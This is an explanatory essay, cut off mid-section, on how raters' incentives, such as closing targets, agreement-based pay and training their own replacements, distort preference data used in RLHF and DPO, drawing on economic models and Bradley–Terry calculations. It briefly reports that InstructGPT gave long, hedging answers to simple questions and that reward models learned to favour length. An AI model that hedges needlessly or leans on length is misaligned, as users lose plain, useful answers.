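# Training AI on ratings from people whose interests differ from those it should serve

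## Who rates the AI, whom it should serve, and how ratings train it

Many AI systems learn part of their behaviour from people who judge their output. Contractors compare answers, office workers correct drafts, and doctors dismiss alerts. Developers then train the system to produce more of what these people favoured. These raters are often neither the organisation that wants the system nor the people its output affects, and they can have their own reasons to favour one output over another.

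Suppose a customer support worker at a travel company has a queue of waiting customers and a target for closing cases. One customer writes that a host has cancelled her booking, and the company's software drafts two replies. The shorter one confirms the refund and says goodbye. The longer one also offers to find another room for the same night, which would probably prompt another message and keep the case open. The worker marks the shorter reply as better and sends it. The customer never sees the longer draft and rates neither, and the company saves the worker's choice as training data. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Airbnb in which support workers compare two drafts while serving customers.

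The principal is the party whose goals the system should serve, here the company. The beneficiary is the person the system's output ultimately reaches, here the customer. The worker, or rater, is the intermediary whose ratings, edits or decisions become training data. A rater-principal gap is the difference between the output the rater has reason to reward and the output the principal would reward with the same information. If the company wants the customer to find another room and book again, its closing target has created such a gap. If it mostly wants short queues, there is no gap, because the worker has rated as the company would have, and only the customer is worse off.

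### Whose goals count

A company and its users may want different things. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, gives the example of a business that wants to maximise the time users spend on its platform, even though those users may not want that.

In medicine, more parties have competing interests in what an AI recommends. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) discusses growth hormone for a short 14-year-old boy with a borderline hormone test and no other explanation for his height. His doctor may weigh the rare harms of two years of daily injections against little or no gain in height. The boy may find even a possible two centimetres worth the trouble, and the insurer and the drug maker may have different views again. *Clinical AI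 Needs Visible Value Labels*, a summary of a 2026 article by Goldberg and colleagues, describes a hypothetical 60-year-old patient with lower back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that earns a fee for each service recommends an MRI scan, while a system tuned by an insurer recommends waiting and physical therapy, and both recommendations are clinically defensible.

Suppose a doctor at that hospital approves the scan and the approval is used to train the system. The rating fits the hospital's goals but not the insurer's, and whether it fits the patient's depends on what the scan is worth to him. A claim that raters distort an AI system is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the principal. The insurer could be a legitimate principal too. Healthcare Innovation's *Why Value Alignment Is Becoming Healthcare AI's Defining Issue* reports that Elevance Health, a large US insurer, wants its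 systems to balance cost against quality of care and keeps human review for denials.

The choice of principal matters most in hard cases. Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* describes an experiment in which the physician Isaac Kohane used his own judgment as the standard. He decided which patient in each of 200 simulated pairs should come first, then gave the same pairs to three leading language models. The models matched his choices well in straightforward cases but much less well in ambiguous ones, where another doctor might also have chosen differently.

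### How a rating becomes behaviour

Developers use ratings to train AI systems in three main ways. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first use the ratings to build a reward model, a program that predicts how much raters would like an output. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 language model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked the model's outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI fitted the reward model to those rankings. In the last step, which used no new human ratings, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to produce answers that scored higher.

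The reward model thus extends the raters' preferences to answers they never saw. If support workers tend to prefer replies that close a case, the model can score such replies higher on every topic. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their models were aligned to the preferences of a particular group, and that the instructions and the setting of a paid job had influenced those preferences. To save money, they had only one contractor label most comparisons, so there was usually no second rating to compare with one given for private reasons.

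Developers can also skip the reward model and train directly on what people accepted. The simplest way is to treat the reply that the worker sent as correct and train the system to reproduce it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead uses pairs of outputs, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single correction can provide three kinds of training data. If the worker deletes the offer to find another room, the edited text can serve as an answer to imitate, the edited and original texts together form a preference pair, and the amount of editing gives a penalty for the system to reduce. A draft that the worker sends unread has no edits, so it gets a perfect score on that last measure.

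Misra and colleagues assume that edits are of reasonable quality because users have a stake in solving their own problem. That is plausible for a programmer who will have to run the code. But a support worker edits on someone else's behalf, and may care more about getting through the queue than about the quality of the edit.

The remaining route uses implicit feedback, behaviour that nobody meant as a rating. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete model on which suggestions programmers accept or reject, and the model handles more than 400 million requests a day. For its coding assistant, Composer, the company converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model, checks the new version for regressions and releases it. This cycle takes about five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026),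 on chat models in a consumer product, describes programs that predict whether a user will regenerate a reply or react with an emoji, but calls the effective use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open question.

Behaviour is harder to interpret than a rating. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) assume that a user copies an answer only when two hidden conditions both hold, namely that the user liked the answer and was disposed to act. A missing copy is therefore weak evidence of dislike, since people seldom copy a chatty reply even when they enjoy it. Their method estimates both conditions, and it recovered preferences more accurately in tests that simulated such behaviour from existing ratings. However, it assumes that nobody copies an answer they dislike. An employee with a target may well send a draft they think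 is second-best, so copying can be misleading evidence of what they prefer.

### Interests that pull a rater away

The most general of these conflicts is over effort, because careful reading takes time and a company that receives only a label cannot tell whether the rater read anything. Economists call this moral hazard, where one party pays another for effort it cannot observe. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models the careless rater as someone who flips a coin. Raters can also use AI to do the work, and *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that several OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for doing so.

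Pay and rejection rules can distort a rating even when the rater reads closely. If a platform refuses to pay for answers that differ from the majority's, a rater who sees merit in the unusual answer is better off not saying so. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union and advocacy report on US data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, lists unclear evaluation metrics, loss of access to work and time pressure among their conditions. Speed targets give a rater reason to favour whichever reply finishes the task, such as the one that says goodbye.

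Some raters are training AI to replace them. *Why training an AI replacement can create a dilemma for workers* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a model by the economists Joshua Gans and Peter Landry in which an AI system needs a worker's cooperation to learn a job and then eliminates that job. Such a worker has reason to withhold their best corrections. The model is theoretical and does not measure how often workers resist. But The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that start-ups are paying white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI.

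Liability and revenue matter most among professionals. A doctor who fears a lawsuit over a missed tumour has reason to approve a draft that recommends one more scan. Yu and colleagues note that legal scholars are still working out who is liable when a doctor overrides an AI recommendation. A clinic paid for each procedure has reason to accept suggestions for procedures. Health economists call this general pattern provider-induced demand, which *Practical implementation of generative artificial intelligence systems in healthcare* describes as the most commonly cited principal–agent problem in the field.

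Finally, a rater may want to steer the result. Someone with firm views on diet might rate an answer they agree with as far better than they believe it is, to outweigh the other raters. In a 2024 model by Hao and Duan, raters misreport to pull the combined verdict towards their own interests. Liu and colleagues contrast these raters with their own coin-flippers.

### Telling an incentive gap from other causes

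A bad rating may come from a lack of skill rather than a conflicting interest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists raters' preference for a fluent wrong answer over a correct one among the common errors in preference data. Paying raters more would not fix this error if they cannot spot the mistake.

Raters also disagree when they answer honestly. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. Whether the remaining disagreement is error depends on the raters' role, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three. If raters extend the designers' judgment to new cases, designers may overrule them freely. If they supply evidence about a fact or a community's views, designers have to take a contrary answer into account. If they have authority, as a representative sample of the public might, their answer counts because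 of who they are, and differing from the designers' view is not an error. Even then, an incentive can corrupt a rating by making it differ from what the rater thinks.

Raters sometimes give answers without having much of an opinion. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent raters from preference data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. Those raters may have had no settled view, or may have read the same question in different ways. But carelessness would also produce inconsistency, so the whole figure cannot be attributed to these two causes.

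Instructions to raters also cause problems when they are vague or ask for the wrong thing, even if raters follow them. Coyne observes that asking which output "best fits company policy" can produce different answers from asking which one most people would find offensive. OpenAI told its contractors to reward epistemic humility, and they seem to have done so. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is partly why InstructGPT gave long, hedging answers to simple questions.

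An incentive gap differs from all of these in that the rating would change if the rater's rewards changed but their information did not. Information here means everything available to the rater, including the outputs, the instructions and their own knowledge. It includes material the rater did not bother to read, because otherwise carelessness would be mistaken for ignorance. For the support worker, the test is to remove the closing target and leave the screen unchanged. If the worker then prefers the longer reply, the target was responsible. If not, the worker may believe that customers like short replies, or may be following guidelines that call for them. A changed rating does not by itself show which version the principal would endorse, since a new bonus can introduce a distortion as easily as remove one. Finding that out requires the principal's own judgment of the same outputs.

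Researchers can seldom tell from records of ordinary work why workers accept an AI's suggestions. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, the fifth of workers with the lowest customer ratings followed the AI's suggestions 39 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the top fifth. The lower-rated workers may have been saving effort, may have lacked the skill to improve on the AI's draft, or may have judged correctly that it was better than what they would have written. Whatever the reason, a system that learned from accepted suggestions would get about twice as many examples from the bottom fifth as from the top fifth if their workloads were equal.

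### The chain from incentive to effect

A rater's private interest can harm someone through training only if four steps occur in turn, and evidence that one step occurs does not show that the next one does.

| Link | Evidence that would establish it | How the chain can break there |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | A pay rule, target or liability that favours one output | The rater does not know of the rule, or does not care |
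| Rating | Ratings that move when rewards change and information does not | Professional habit or checking keeps the rating honest |
| Learned behaviour | Systems that differ only in these ratings and behave differently | Filters remove the ratings, or other data outweigh them |
| Effect on the beneficiary | Outcomes for customers, patients or users | The beneficiary is no worse off, or even gains |

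Developers usually test a reward model by comparing its predictions with ratings held back from training. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which concerns raters under sustained strain, points out that this test can't detect distortion caused by the strain if the held-back ratings come from the same people. The paper leaves the size of the effect unknown, but the same reasoning applies to raters' incentives. A reward model that gives high scores to case-closing replies may pass the test because it accurately predicts support workers' ratings, even if those ratings don't reflect the interests of the people the AI should serve.

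In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert asks whether labels people produce at work carry over to end users, and whether raters follow their instructions or their own values. He notes that companies keep their RLHF data and methods closed, so outsiders cannot check whether a trained model reflects the instructions its raters received.

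## Why a rater might misreport: four economic models

There is little direct evidence of raters' motives, so we have to rely partly on economic theory. Economic models can show when a rater would benefit from misreporting and what an employer would have to change to stop it, but not how often raters misreport. The four models below concern agreement with a superior, convenience, job loss and the wish to steer the result. The two oldest describe ordinary offices and factories, so they need some adapting before they apply to AI.

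### Agreeing with the reviewer

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) explains why workers might report what they think their manager believes. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes the basic version. A manager wants to estimate a number, such as the best value for a design parameter, and has a rough estimate of her own. She hires a worker to investigate. The harder he works, the more accurate his estimate becomes, but she can't observe his effort and nobody will ever learn the true number. She can only compare his report with her own estimate, so she pays him more when the two are close. This gives him a reason to look for the right answer, but also a reason to find out what she thinks. The time he spends finding out her opinion is of no use to her, because she already knows it.

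A rater is in the same position if a company checks her ratings against a reviewer's. Suppose she compares answers A and B and is 70 percent sure that A is better. She also thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the reviewer will choose B, perhaps because B is longer and he tends to like long answers. The company pays her a dollar for each rating that matches his. She expects to earn 40 cents on average if she reports A and 60 cents if she reports B, so she reports B. If the company could instead pay her for choosing the better answer, she would expect to earn 70 cents for A and 30 cents for B.

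This is a rater-principal gap even if the reviewer is himself the principal. He would have wanted A if he had known what the rater knew. Instead, she gives him a prediction of his own opinion, and her evidence for A never reaches the training data.

The example depends on the reviewer leaning towards B. If he instead picks the better answer 80 percent of the time, whichever it is, the rater expects him to choose A with probability 62 percent (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), so she expects to earn more by reporting honestly. With only two answers to choose from, paying for agreement keeps a rater honest as long as the reviewer does better than chance and his mistakes don't favor one answer in a way she can predict. Conformity therefore requires both that the employer can't check reports against the truth and that the worker knows something about the superior's opinion that the truth alone would not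 reveal. A rater can easily learn this from past rejections and a reviewer's comments.

A company can weaken the first condition by mixing gold questions, which have known answers, with ordinary ones. If the rater can't tell which are which and is equally sure of her judgment on both, she does better by reporting A once gold questions make up more than a third of the checks. Checks against an expert's label are weakest on close calls. Liu and colleagues show that careful and careless raters then produce similar data, so the company has to audit many more samples to tell them apart.

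Comparing raters with one another creates a similar problem. If a company pays for agreement, raters who all choose the longer answer will agree every time without reading either one. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews a more careful scheme called peer prediction, which pays people according to how well their answer predicts someone else's. Under the scheme's assumptions, a rater does best by answering honestly if the others do. But they may all earn more by coordinating on some other way of answering.

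Prendergast expects conformity to make decisions more centralised. He also concludes that a firm may do better without incentive pay, because a fixed salary gives the worker no reason to shift his report toward the manager's estimate, though it also gives him no reason to work hard. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute this trade-off between honesty and effort. They show that an optimally designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can induce both. On their account, conformity results from how a firm pays, which the firm could in principle change.

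A manager could also hide her opinion until the report is in. A counterargument on Overcoming Bias is that the bosses of real yes-men usually make their views plain, possibly because their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. Secrecy can also waste the worker's effort. In *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations* (de Bettignies and Zabojnik, 2013), the worker gains only if the manager's final estimate is close to the truth, so he has no reason to flatter her. Telling him what she knows still makes his own effort matter less, but it also saves him from rediscovering it. Companies that employ raters face a similar choice, because detailed guidelines and worked examples help raters apply a standard consistently but also help them guess what the reviewer will say.

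Some field evidence suggests that people work to please whoever judges them. In a large randomised experiment among Chinese local civil servants, de Janvry, He and colleagues found that employees tried to influence their particular evaluator (*Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*). This supports Prendergast's assumption, but it comes from government offices, where employees know their evaluator far better than an online contractor is likely to.

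### Approving what makes the job easier

A supervisor may also misreport because the person he supervises gains from it and can return the favour. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, studies a chain of a principal, a supervisor and an agent who does the productive work. In his factory example, the agent makes parts, some of them faulty, and the principal sees only that the parts arrive. The supervisor, a production engineer, inspects a sample and reports how many are faulty, but he can forge evidence to make the number look smaller.

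If the principal can see every payment, she can solve the problem cheaply by paying the engineer a fixed wage, which leaves him nothing to gain from lying, and cutting the agent's pay when the engineer reports many faults. But if the agent can secretly reward the engineer, the two can split the money the agent saves when the engineer reports few faults. The engineer then always reports few faults, so the principal learns nothing from him and would be better off not hiring him.

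Tirole doesn't think such favours are usually monetary. He cites the sociologist Crozier, whose studies of a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly found that foremen mostly sided with their employees and that managers struggled to get information out of them.

The extreme result depends on the principal having no other sign of quality. Tirole notes that if she can observe some outcome that varies with quality, she can tie the engineer's reward to it and give him a reason to be strict. The kind of report matters too. *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000) shows that in a similar three-level model, collusion costs the principal nothing extra if the report is hard information, meaning roughly that others can verify it. A company can check a rater's claim that a cited source does not exist, but not a claim that one reply reads better than another.

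An AI system can take the agent's place in this model, and the support worker can take the engineer's. A draft that closes the case shortens the worker's queue as soon as she approves it, so the favour comes with the output itself, although the system has no money and makes no bargain. Neither side has to trust the other to keep a promise. If convenient drafts get better ratings, training makes them more common, even if the system has no intention of pleasing her and no information about her targets. Training can find by trial and error which drafts suit the worker, whereas the agent in the factory has to work out what the engineer wants.

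This difference changes which remedies work. A fixed salary does not remove the problem, because an easy draft saves a salaried worker as much typing. Tirole argues that long relationships help coalitions survive, and thinks this is why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. Rotating raters would do little about convenience, since the next support worker has the same queue and closing target. His suggestion to reward the supervisor for outcomes fits this case better. The company could base part of the worker's bonus on whether customers book again, although many things besides the reply affect that.

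Convenience may matter even more for whether a rater checks the output at all. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to an agent who pays the supervisor to stop monitoring before there is anything to report. A draft that looks good enough to send unread has a similar effect. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, use AI and check the result, or accept the result unchecked. In this model, a more capable AI can lower the quality of the work, because workers who are efficient at the task but unreliable at checking may switch from doing it themselves to accepting whatever the AI produces. If a company trains its AI on these workers' approvals, the approvals may also become less informative as the AI improves.

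A company could respond by having someone check the raters. Prendergast and Topel (1993) warn in *Favoritism in Organizations* that directly monitoring supervisors' decisions to stop them playing favourites can create yes-men. They expect firms to make pay less sensitive to performance and to follow bureaucratic rules instead. Similarly, auditing a rater's approvals may stop her from waving through easy drafts, but it gives her a reason to approve whatever the reviewer would approve.

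### Training a replacement

*Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) opens with the resistance at Meta when the company recorded employees' computer activity as training data. It models a worker who is teaching an AI system their own job and can shirk, cooperate or obstruct. A worker who shirks makes no effort and produces nothing. One who cooperates does the job in a way that lets the system learn it. One who obstructs keeps producing but leaves the system little to learn from, for example by dealing with customers on unrecorded channels or leaving exceptions unlabelled. The firm can't directly see which option the worker has chosen, but it catches shirking and obstruction with some probability over time.

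The starting point is Shapiro and Stiglitz's standard theory of wages, in which the threat of dismissal makes people work only if losing the job would leave them worse off. Firms therefore make the job worth more to the worker than being without it, and economists call the difference the worker's rent. Suppose effort costs the worker the equivalent of $1,000 a month, and a shirker keeps the job for five months on average before the firm notices. The rent has to be at least $5,000, because each month of shirking saves the worker $1,000 and carries roughly a one-in-five risk of losing the job.

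Now the firm adds an AI system that would take 20 months on average to learn the job from a cooperative worker. Cooperating is no longer safe, since it brings the end of the job closer. A shirker teaches the system nothing and faces only the risk of dismissal. Shirking therefore adds less to the worker's total risk of losing the job than it did before, and dismissal becomes a weaker threat. If *c* is the monthly cost of effort, *s* the monthly rate at which the firm catches shirkers and *t* the monthly rate at which training finishes, the smallest rent that keeps the worker cooperating rather than shirking is

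*c* / (*s* − *t*)

With *c* at $1,000, *s* at one in five and *t* at one in 20, the rent rises from $5,000 to about $6,700. The firm has to provide this larger rent over a shorter period of employment, and both changes raise monthly pay. The worker is better off than without the AI, even though the AI is meant to replace them.

Faster training makes this much more expensive. When training takes 10 months on average, the required rent in the example is $10,000, and at six months it is $30,000. Beyond some speed, training even faster raises the worker's rent by more than it raises the combined gain to worker and firm, so a firm that can choose its speed will stop there. Gans and Landry call this the rent limit.

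The model also has an obstruction limit, which is the fastest the firm can train the AI without giving the worker a reason to obstruct. A worker who cooperates keeps the job until training finishes, while one who obstructs keeps it until the firm finds out. If obstruction takes 15 months on average to detect, a worker paid only a wage will obstruct any training that would finish sooner than that. The firm foresees this, so it trains more slowly and the worker cooperates. Nobody obstructs in the model's equilibrium, but the possibility of obstruction can still set the pace of automation. A lack of reported sabotage therefore doesn't show that workers' incentives are unimportant.

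Employment can rise or fall as a result. If the AI learns slowly, the firm may create a job that pays more than the worker produces, because the worker is also training the AI, which is an asset to the firm. If the AI learns quickly, the firm may eliminate the job rather than pay the higher wage, and the AI then never learns to do it.

A bonus on completion would remove these distortions. In the example, promising the worker $5,000 when training finishes fully replaces the rent they would have had without AI. The worker then has no reason to delay, the firm can train as fast as the technology allows, and wages during training don't need to be higher than before. The worker also stops gaining from the AI. A smaller bonus loosens the limits on training speed but doesn't remove the whole effect.

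Workers have reason to doubt the promised bonus, because once the system works, the firm gains by denying that a particular worker's cooperation completed it. Many AI systems also lack a clear moment of completion. Cursor, for example, updates its coding assistant every few hours, and it would be hard to say which version finished the job. If workers expect the firm to dispute the bonus, they will value it at less than its stated amount and will again have a reason to obstruct.

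Other assumptions lead to other motives for withholding. In Cullen, Li and Li's model, which Gans and Landry call the closest to their own work, workers hold back knowledge to protect their position in the wage bargaining that follows the AI's training. In *Incentives for Digital Twins* (Wu and Sundararajan, 2025), a worker decides how much to invest in an AI that copies their individual style. The copy may eventually replace the worker, but it may also help them produce better work more efficiently, so some workers have a reason to train it well.

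For raters, the most important assumption in Gans and Landry's model is that one worker's cooperation determines whether the system learns. That fits a specialist whose knowledge nobody else has, but it fits a large pool of contractors poorly, because one contractor who withholds corrections hardly delays being replaced unless the others do the same. Workers in this model obstruct by withholding information rather than by giving wrong answers. A rater might do this by approving a response without explaining what was missing.

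### Steering the result

A rater who cares how the system behaves may misreport even when nobody checks the ratings and pay is fixed. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models a group of raters who each want the trained system to suit their own preferences. Each rater knows their own preferences, but the developer sees only their choices between pairs of outputs. The developer tries to train a system that maximises the raters' average welfare, meaning how much they value its behaviour on average.

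Choices between pairs can convey how strongly someone feels, because the developer assumes that people choose more consistently when they care more. In the standard formula, a rater who values one output one unit more than another picks it about 73 percent of the time, rising to about 95 percent if the difference is three units. A rater can therefore exaggerate a preference by picking the favourite more consistently than they would if they were answering honestly.

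A training method is strategyproof if no rater can expect to gain by misreporting. More exactly, whatever the other raters report, each rater must expect to benefit at least as much from the trained system by choosing according to their true preferences as by choosing according to any other preferences. Raters therefore don't need to predict what their colleagues will do to know that honesty is their best choice.

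Existing methods fail this test. One of the paper's proofs uses two raters and two outputs, which the travel company's replies can illustrate. The first rater cares only about brevity, and the second cares only about how much help a reply offers. A balanced draft scores 0.5 on each, and a short draft scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on help. The developer adds up the raters' scores and trains the system to produce the draft with the higher total.

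| | Balanced draft | Short draft |
|---|---|---|
| First rater's true score | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second rater's true score | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| First rater's score when pretending to dislike help | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after the misreport | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Honest ratings produce the balanced draft. If the first rater pretends to dislike help as much as she likes brevity, she gets the short draft, which raises her benefit from 0.5 to 0.75 and leaves the second rater with no benefit. But to be sure of gaining, the first rater has to know roughly how the second will rate and how the developer combines the scores, and few contractors would know this.

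The damage can be far worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one dishonest rater makes a recent method for maximising total welfare perform almost as badly as possible. All the other raters moderately prefer one output. The dishonest rater slightly prefers another, which also has a lot of a feature that nobody values, such as an unusual layout. By claiming to care intensely about the layout, this rater outweighs all the others. The rater gains very little, and everyone else gets nothing. This worst case requires that one person can claim a preference as strong as everyone else's combined.

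The paper shows that ruling out manipulation altogether can greatly reduce welfare. With *k* raters, any strategyproof method will in the worst case deliver no more than 1/*k* of the average welfare that the best system would have achieved. For 40 raters, about as many as OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, that is 2.5 percent. More data does not raise this limit, which holds even if the developer knows the reported preferences perfectly.

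The proof treats training as an election in which each possible output is a candidate and each rater is a voter. A strategyproof training method would then give a voting rule under which no voter can gain by misreporting their preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that when at least three candidates can win, the only such rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins.

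Suppose one of 10 raters is the dictator. The dictator values output X at 1 and output Y at 0.99, while the other nine value X at 0 and Y at 1. The rule picks X, for a total value of 1, when Y would have produced 9.99. A rule that only chooses between two fixed outputs also resists manipulation, but both outputs may be nearly worthless to everyone. Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem, because Gibbard later proved that any strategyproof lottery is a mixture of these two kinds of rule.

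To do better, the developer has to assume something about the preferences or the outputs. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method in which the developer first estimates, separately for each rater, how much weight they put on each feature of an output, with a margin of error. The method then takes the median of the raters' weights for each feature, scores each possible system by the lowest value consistent with the margins of error, and chooses the system with the highest score. They call the method pessimistic because it uses this lowest value.

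Using the median instead of the average makes exaggeration pointless. Suppose five raters put weights of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3 on brevity. The average is 0.6 and the median is 1, so both favour shorter replies. If the rater at −2 claims to be at −100, the average falls to −19 and the system learns to write long replies, but the median stays at 1. This rater could move the median only by claiming a weight above 1, which would push the system towards even shorter replies, the opposite of what they want.

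The guarantee is approximate because the developer has to estimate the weights from a limited number of choices. The bound on how much a rater can gain by misreporting shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons they make, so four times as many comparisons halve it. Those comparisons also have to cover the whole range of ways the system might behave, including bad behavior that a dishonest rater might try to bring about.

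The most demanding assumption is that the developer can adjust each feature independently. Formally, the average feature values that different systems can achieve must fill a box, so that every combination of high and low values is available. This often fails for real replies. For example, an offer to find another room makes a message longer, so the company can't maximise both help and brevity. The method also assumes that a rater's preferences are a weighted sum of features the developer already knows.

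The median can miss the best system even when everyone is honest. The proof that the method approaches the best average welfare relies on the median approaching the average as the number of raters grows. That fails when opinion is lopsided. If 60 percent of raters put a weight of 1 on brevity and 40 percent put −5 on it, the median is 1 and the average is −1.4, however many raters there are. The method would favor short replies, which would harm the minority more than they helped the majority.

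In all of these results, success means high average welfare for the raters themselves. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the raters represent the population the system should serve, which is reasonable when a developer recruits a sample of the public to say what they want. But support workers do not represent the customers they write to or the company that employs them. If they all prefer replies that close the case, their ratings will train a system that closes cases, even if they rate honestly. A company that wanted customers to book again would need to ask different people for ratings or change its workers' targets.

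## What training does with careless ratings and with biased ones

A developer can see which output a rater chose, but not why. Careless choices that favour no particular kind of output mostly weaken what an AI system learns from the other ratings. When many raters err in the same direction, the system learns their error, and training can turn a slight bias in the ratings into something the system does most of the time. Both results follow from the formula developers commonly use to turn choices into rewards.

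### From choices to rewards

The formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every output a number, its reward, and assumes that raters usually pick the output with the higher reward but sometimes pick the other one. If outputs A and B have rewards *r*(A) and *r*(B), the probability that a rater picks A is

exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B)))

How often raters pick one output over another depends only on the gap between the two rewards. If there is no gap, raters split evenly, and if the gap is 1.39, they pick the better output 80 percent of the time. Fitting a reward model reverses this calculation. If raters pick A with probability *p*, the gap is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), the odds that they pick A. A developer rarely has many ratings of the same pair, so the reward model pools evidence from similar pairs. DPO, which trains directly on the choices,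 relies on the same formula, so the same errors affect it.

### Coin flips weaken the signal

Suppose raters judge a share η of items carefully and flip a coin for the rest, as in the model by Liu and colleagues. They then pick A with probability

1/2 + η(*p* − 1/2)

where *p* is the probability for a careful rater. Say that careful support workers would prefer the reply that offers another room 80 percent of the time, but they read only half the pairs. They will pick that reply in 65 percent of comparisons. The reward gap falls from 1.39 to 0.62, but the more helpful reply still gets the higher reward.

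More ratings help the developer find this order. The helpful reply's lead over an even split has halved, from 30 percentage points to 15, and random error shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so the developer needs roughly four times as many to be equally sure of the result. More ratings do not restore the original gap, though a developer who knew η could calculate it.

Random ratings shrink large gaps in score the most. If careful raters reject a dangerous reply 99 percent of the time, the gap is 4.6, but it drops to about 1.1 when half the ratings are random. No gap can be larger than about 1.1 at this level of carelessness, so a disastrous reply scores only moderately lower than a mediocre one.

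Experiments on reward models broadly fit this account. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed randomly chosen labels in a public preference dataset and trained reward models of two sizes on it. The average reward gap halved when about 16 percent of the labels were reversed for the smaller model and about 33 percent for the larger one. Reversing one label has the same average effect as replacing two with coin flips, so these figures correspond to careless ratings on about a third and two-thirds of items.

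The share of pairs that the models ranked correctly was much less sensitive, falling by only 0.9 percentage points when 10 percent of the labels were reversed. A developer who checks accuracy alone could therefore miss much of the damage. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model trained with a quarter of its labels randomised still scored 80 percent on RewardBench, a standard test. The score fell to 53 percent, close to chance, when all the labels were random.

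The lost signal can still slow training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a language model slowly if it gives that model's outputs nearly equal rewards.

Liu and colleagues' formula also assumes that raters are equally careless on every item, but where the errors fall can matter a great deal. When Wu reversed the 30 percent of labels on the closest calls, the smaller model's preferences flipped on 40 percent of pairs, compared with 23 percent when the reversed labels were on the clearest cases. After Wu reversed half the labels, which made them pure noise, the reward model still tended to give longer outputs higher scores.

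### A shared lean looks like quality

Now suppose that every rater reads carefully but gives extra credit to outputs with a particular feature. Support workers with a target for closing cases, for example, might favour replies that close the case. Let *q* be the reward that the company would give a reply if it had the same information as the workers, and let *b* be the bonus that workers add if the reply closes the case. They choose as if the reward of a closing reply were *q* + *b*, and the data don't distinguish the bonus from quality, so a reward model that fits their choices perfectly learns *q* + *b*.

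With a bonus of 0.5, workers pick the closing reply 62 percent of the time when two replies are otherwise equally good. A developer with 100 such comparisons could estimate this rate to within about 10 percentage points, and one with 10,000 to within about one point. More data from the same workers makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove their bias.

Hiring more people from the same pool doesn't remove the lean either. Raters who share working conditions may also make similar errors, in which case they provide less information than the same number of independent raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives an illustrative calculation in which 1,000 raters, working in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the estimate less certain but doesn't change the average lean.

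*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves that ratings alone cannot separate a bias that all raters share from real quality. If the developer adds 0.5 to the reward of every closing reply and subtracts 0.5 from every worker's bias towards such replies, the predicted choices stay the same. The developer can still learn from the ratings how raters differ from one another, provided that their comparisons overlap. If one team has a closing target and another doesn't, the developer can measure how much more the first team favours closing replies. To decide which team is right, the developer needs outside information, such as ratings from people the developer knows to be unbiased.

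*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) considers feedback that is wrong only in certain situations. It shows that a limited number of ratings may not be enough to distinguish two goals that differ only in those situations. The problem goes away if the developer can identify the situations and get reliable feedback on them. For instance, the travel company could send cancelled bookings to reviewers who have no closing target.

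### How a small lean grows

In RLHF, the developer balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty usually depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and a number β sets its strength. The ideal system under this objective produces each output with a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(reward / β)

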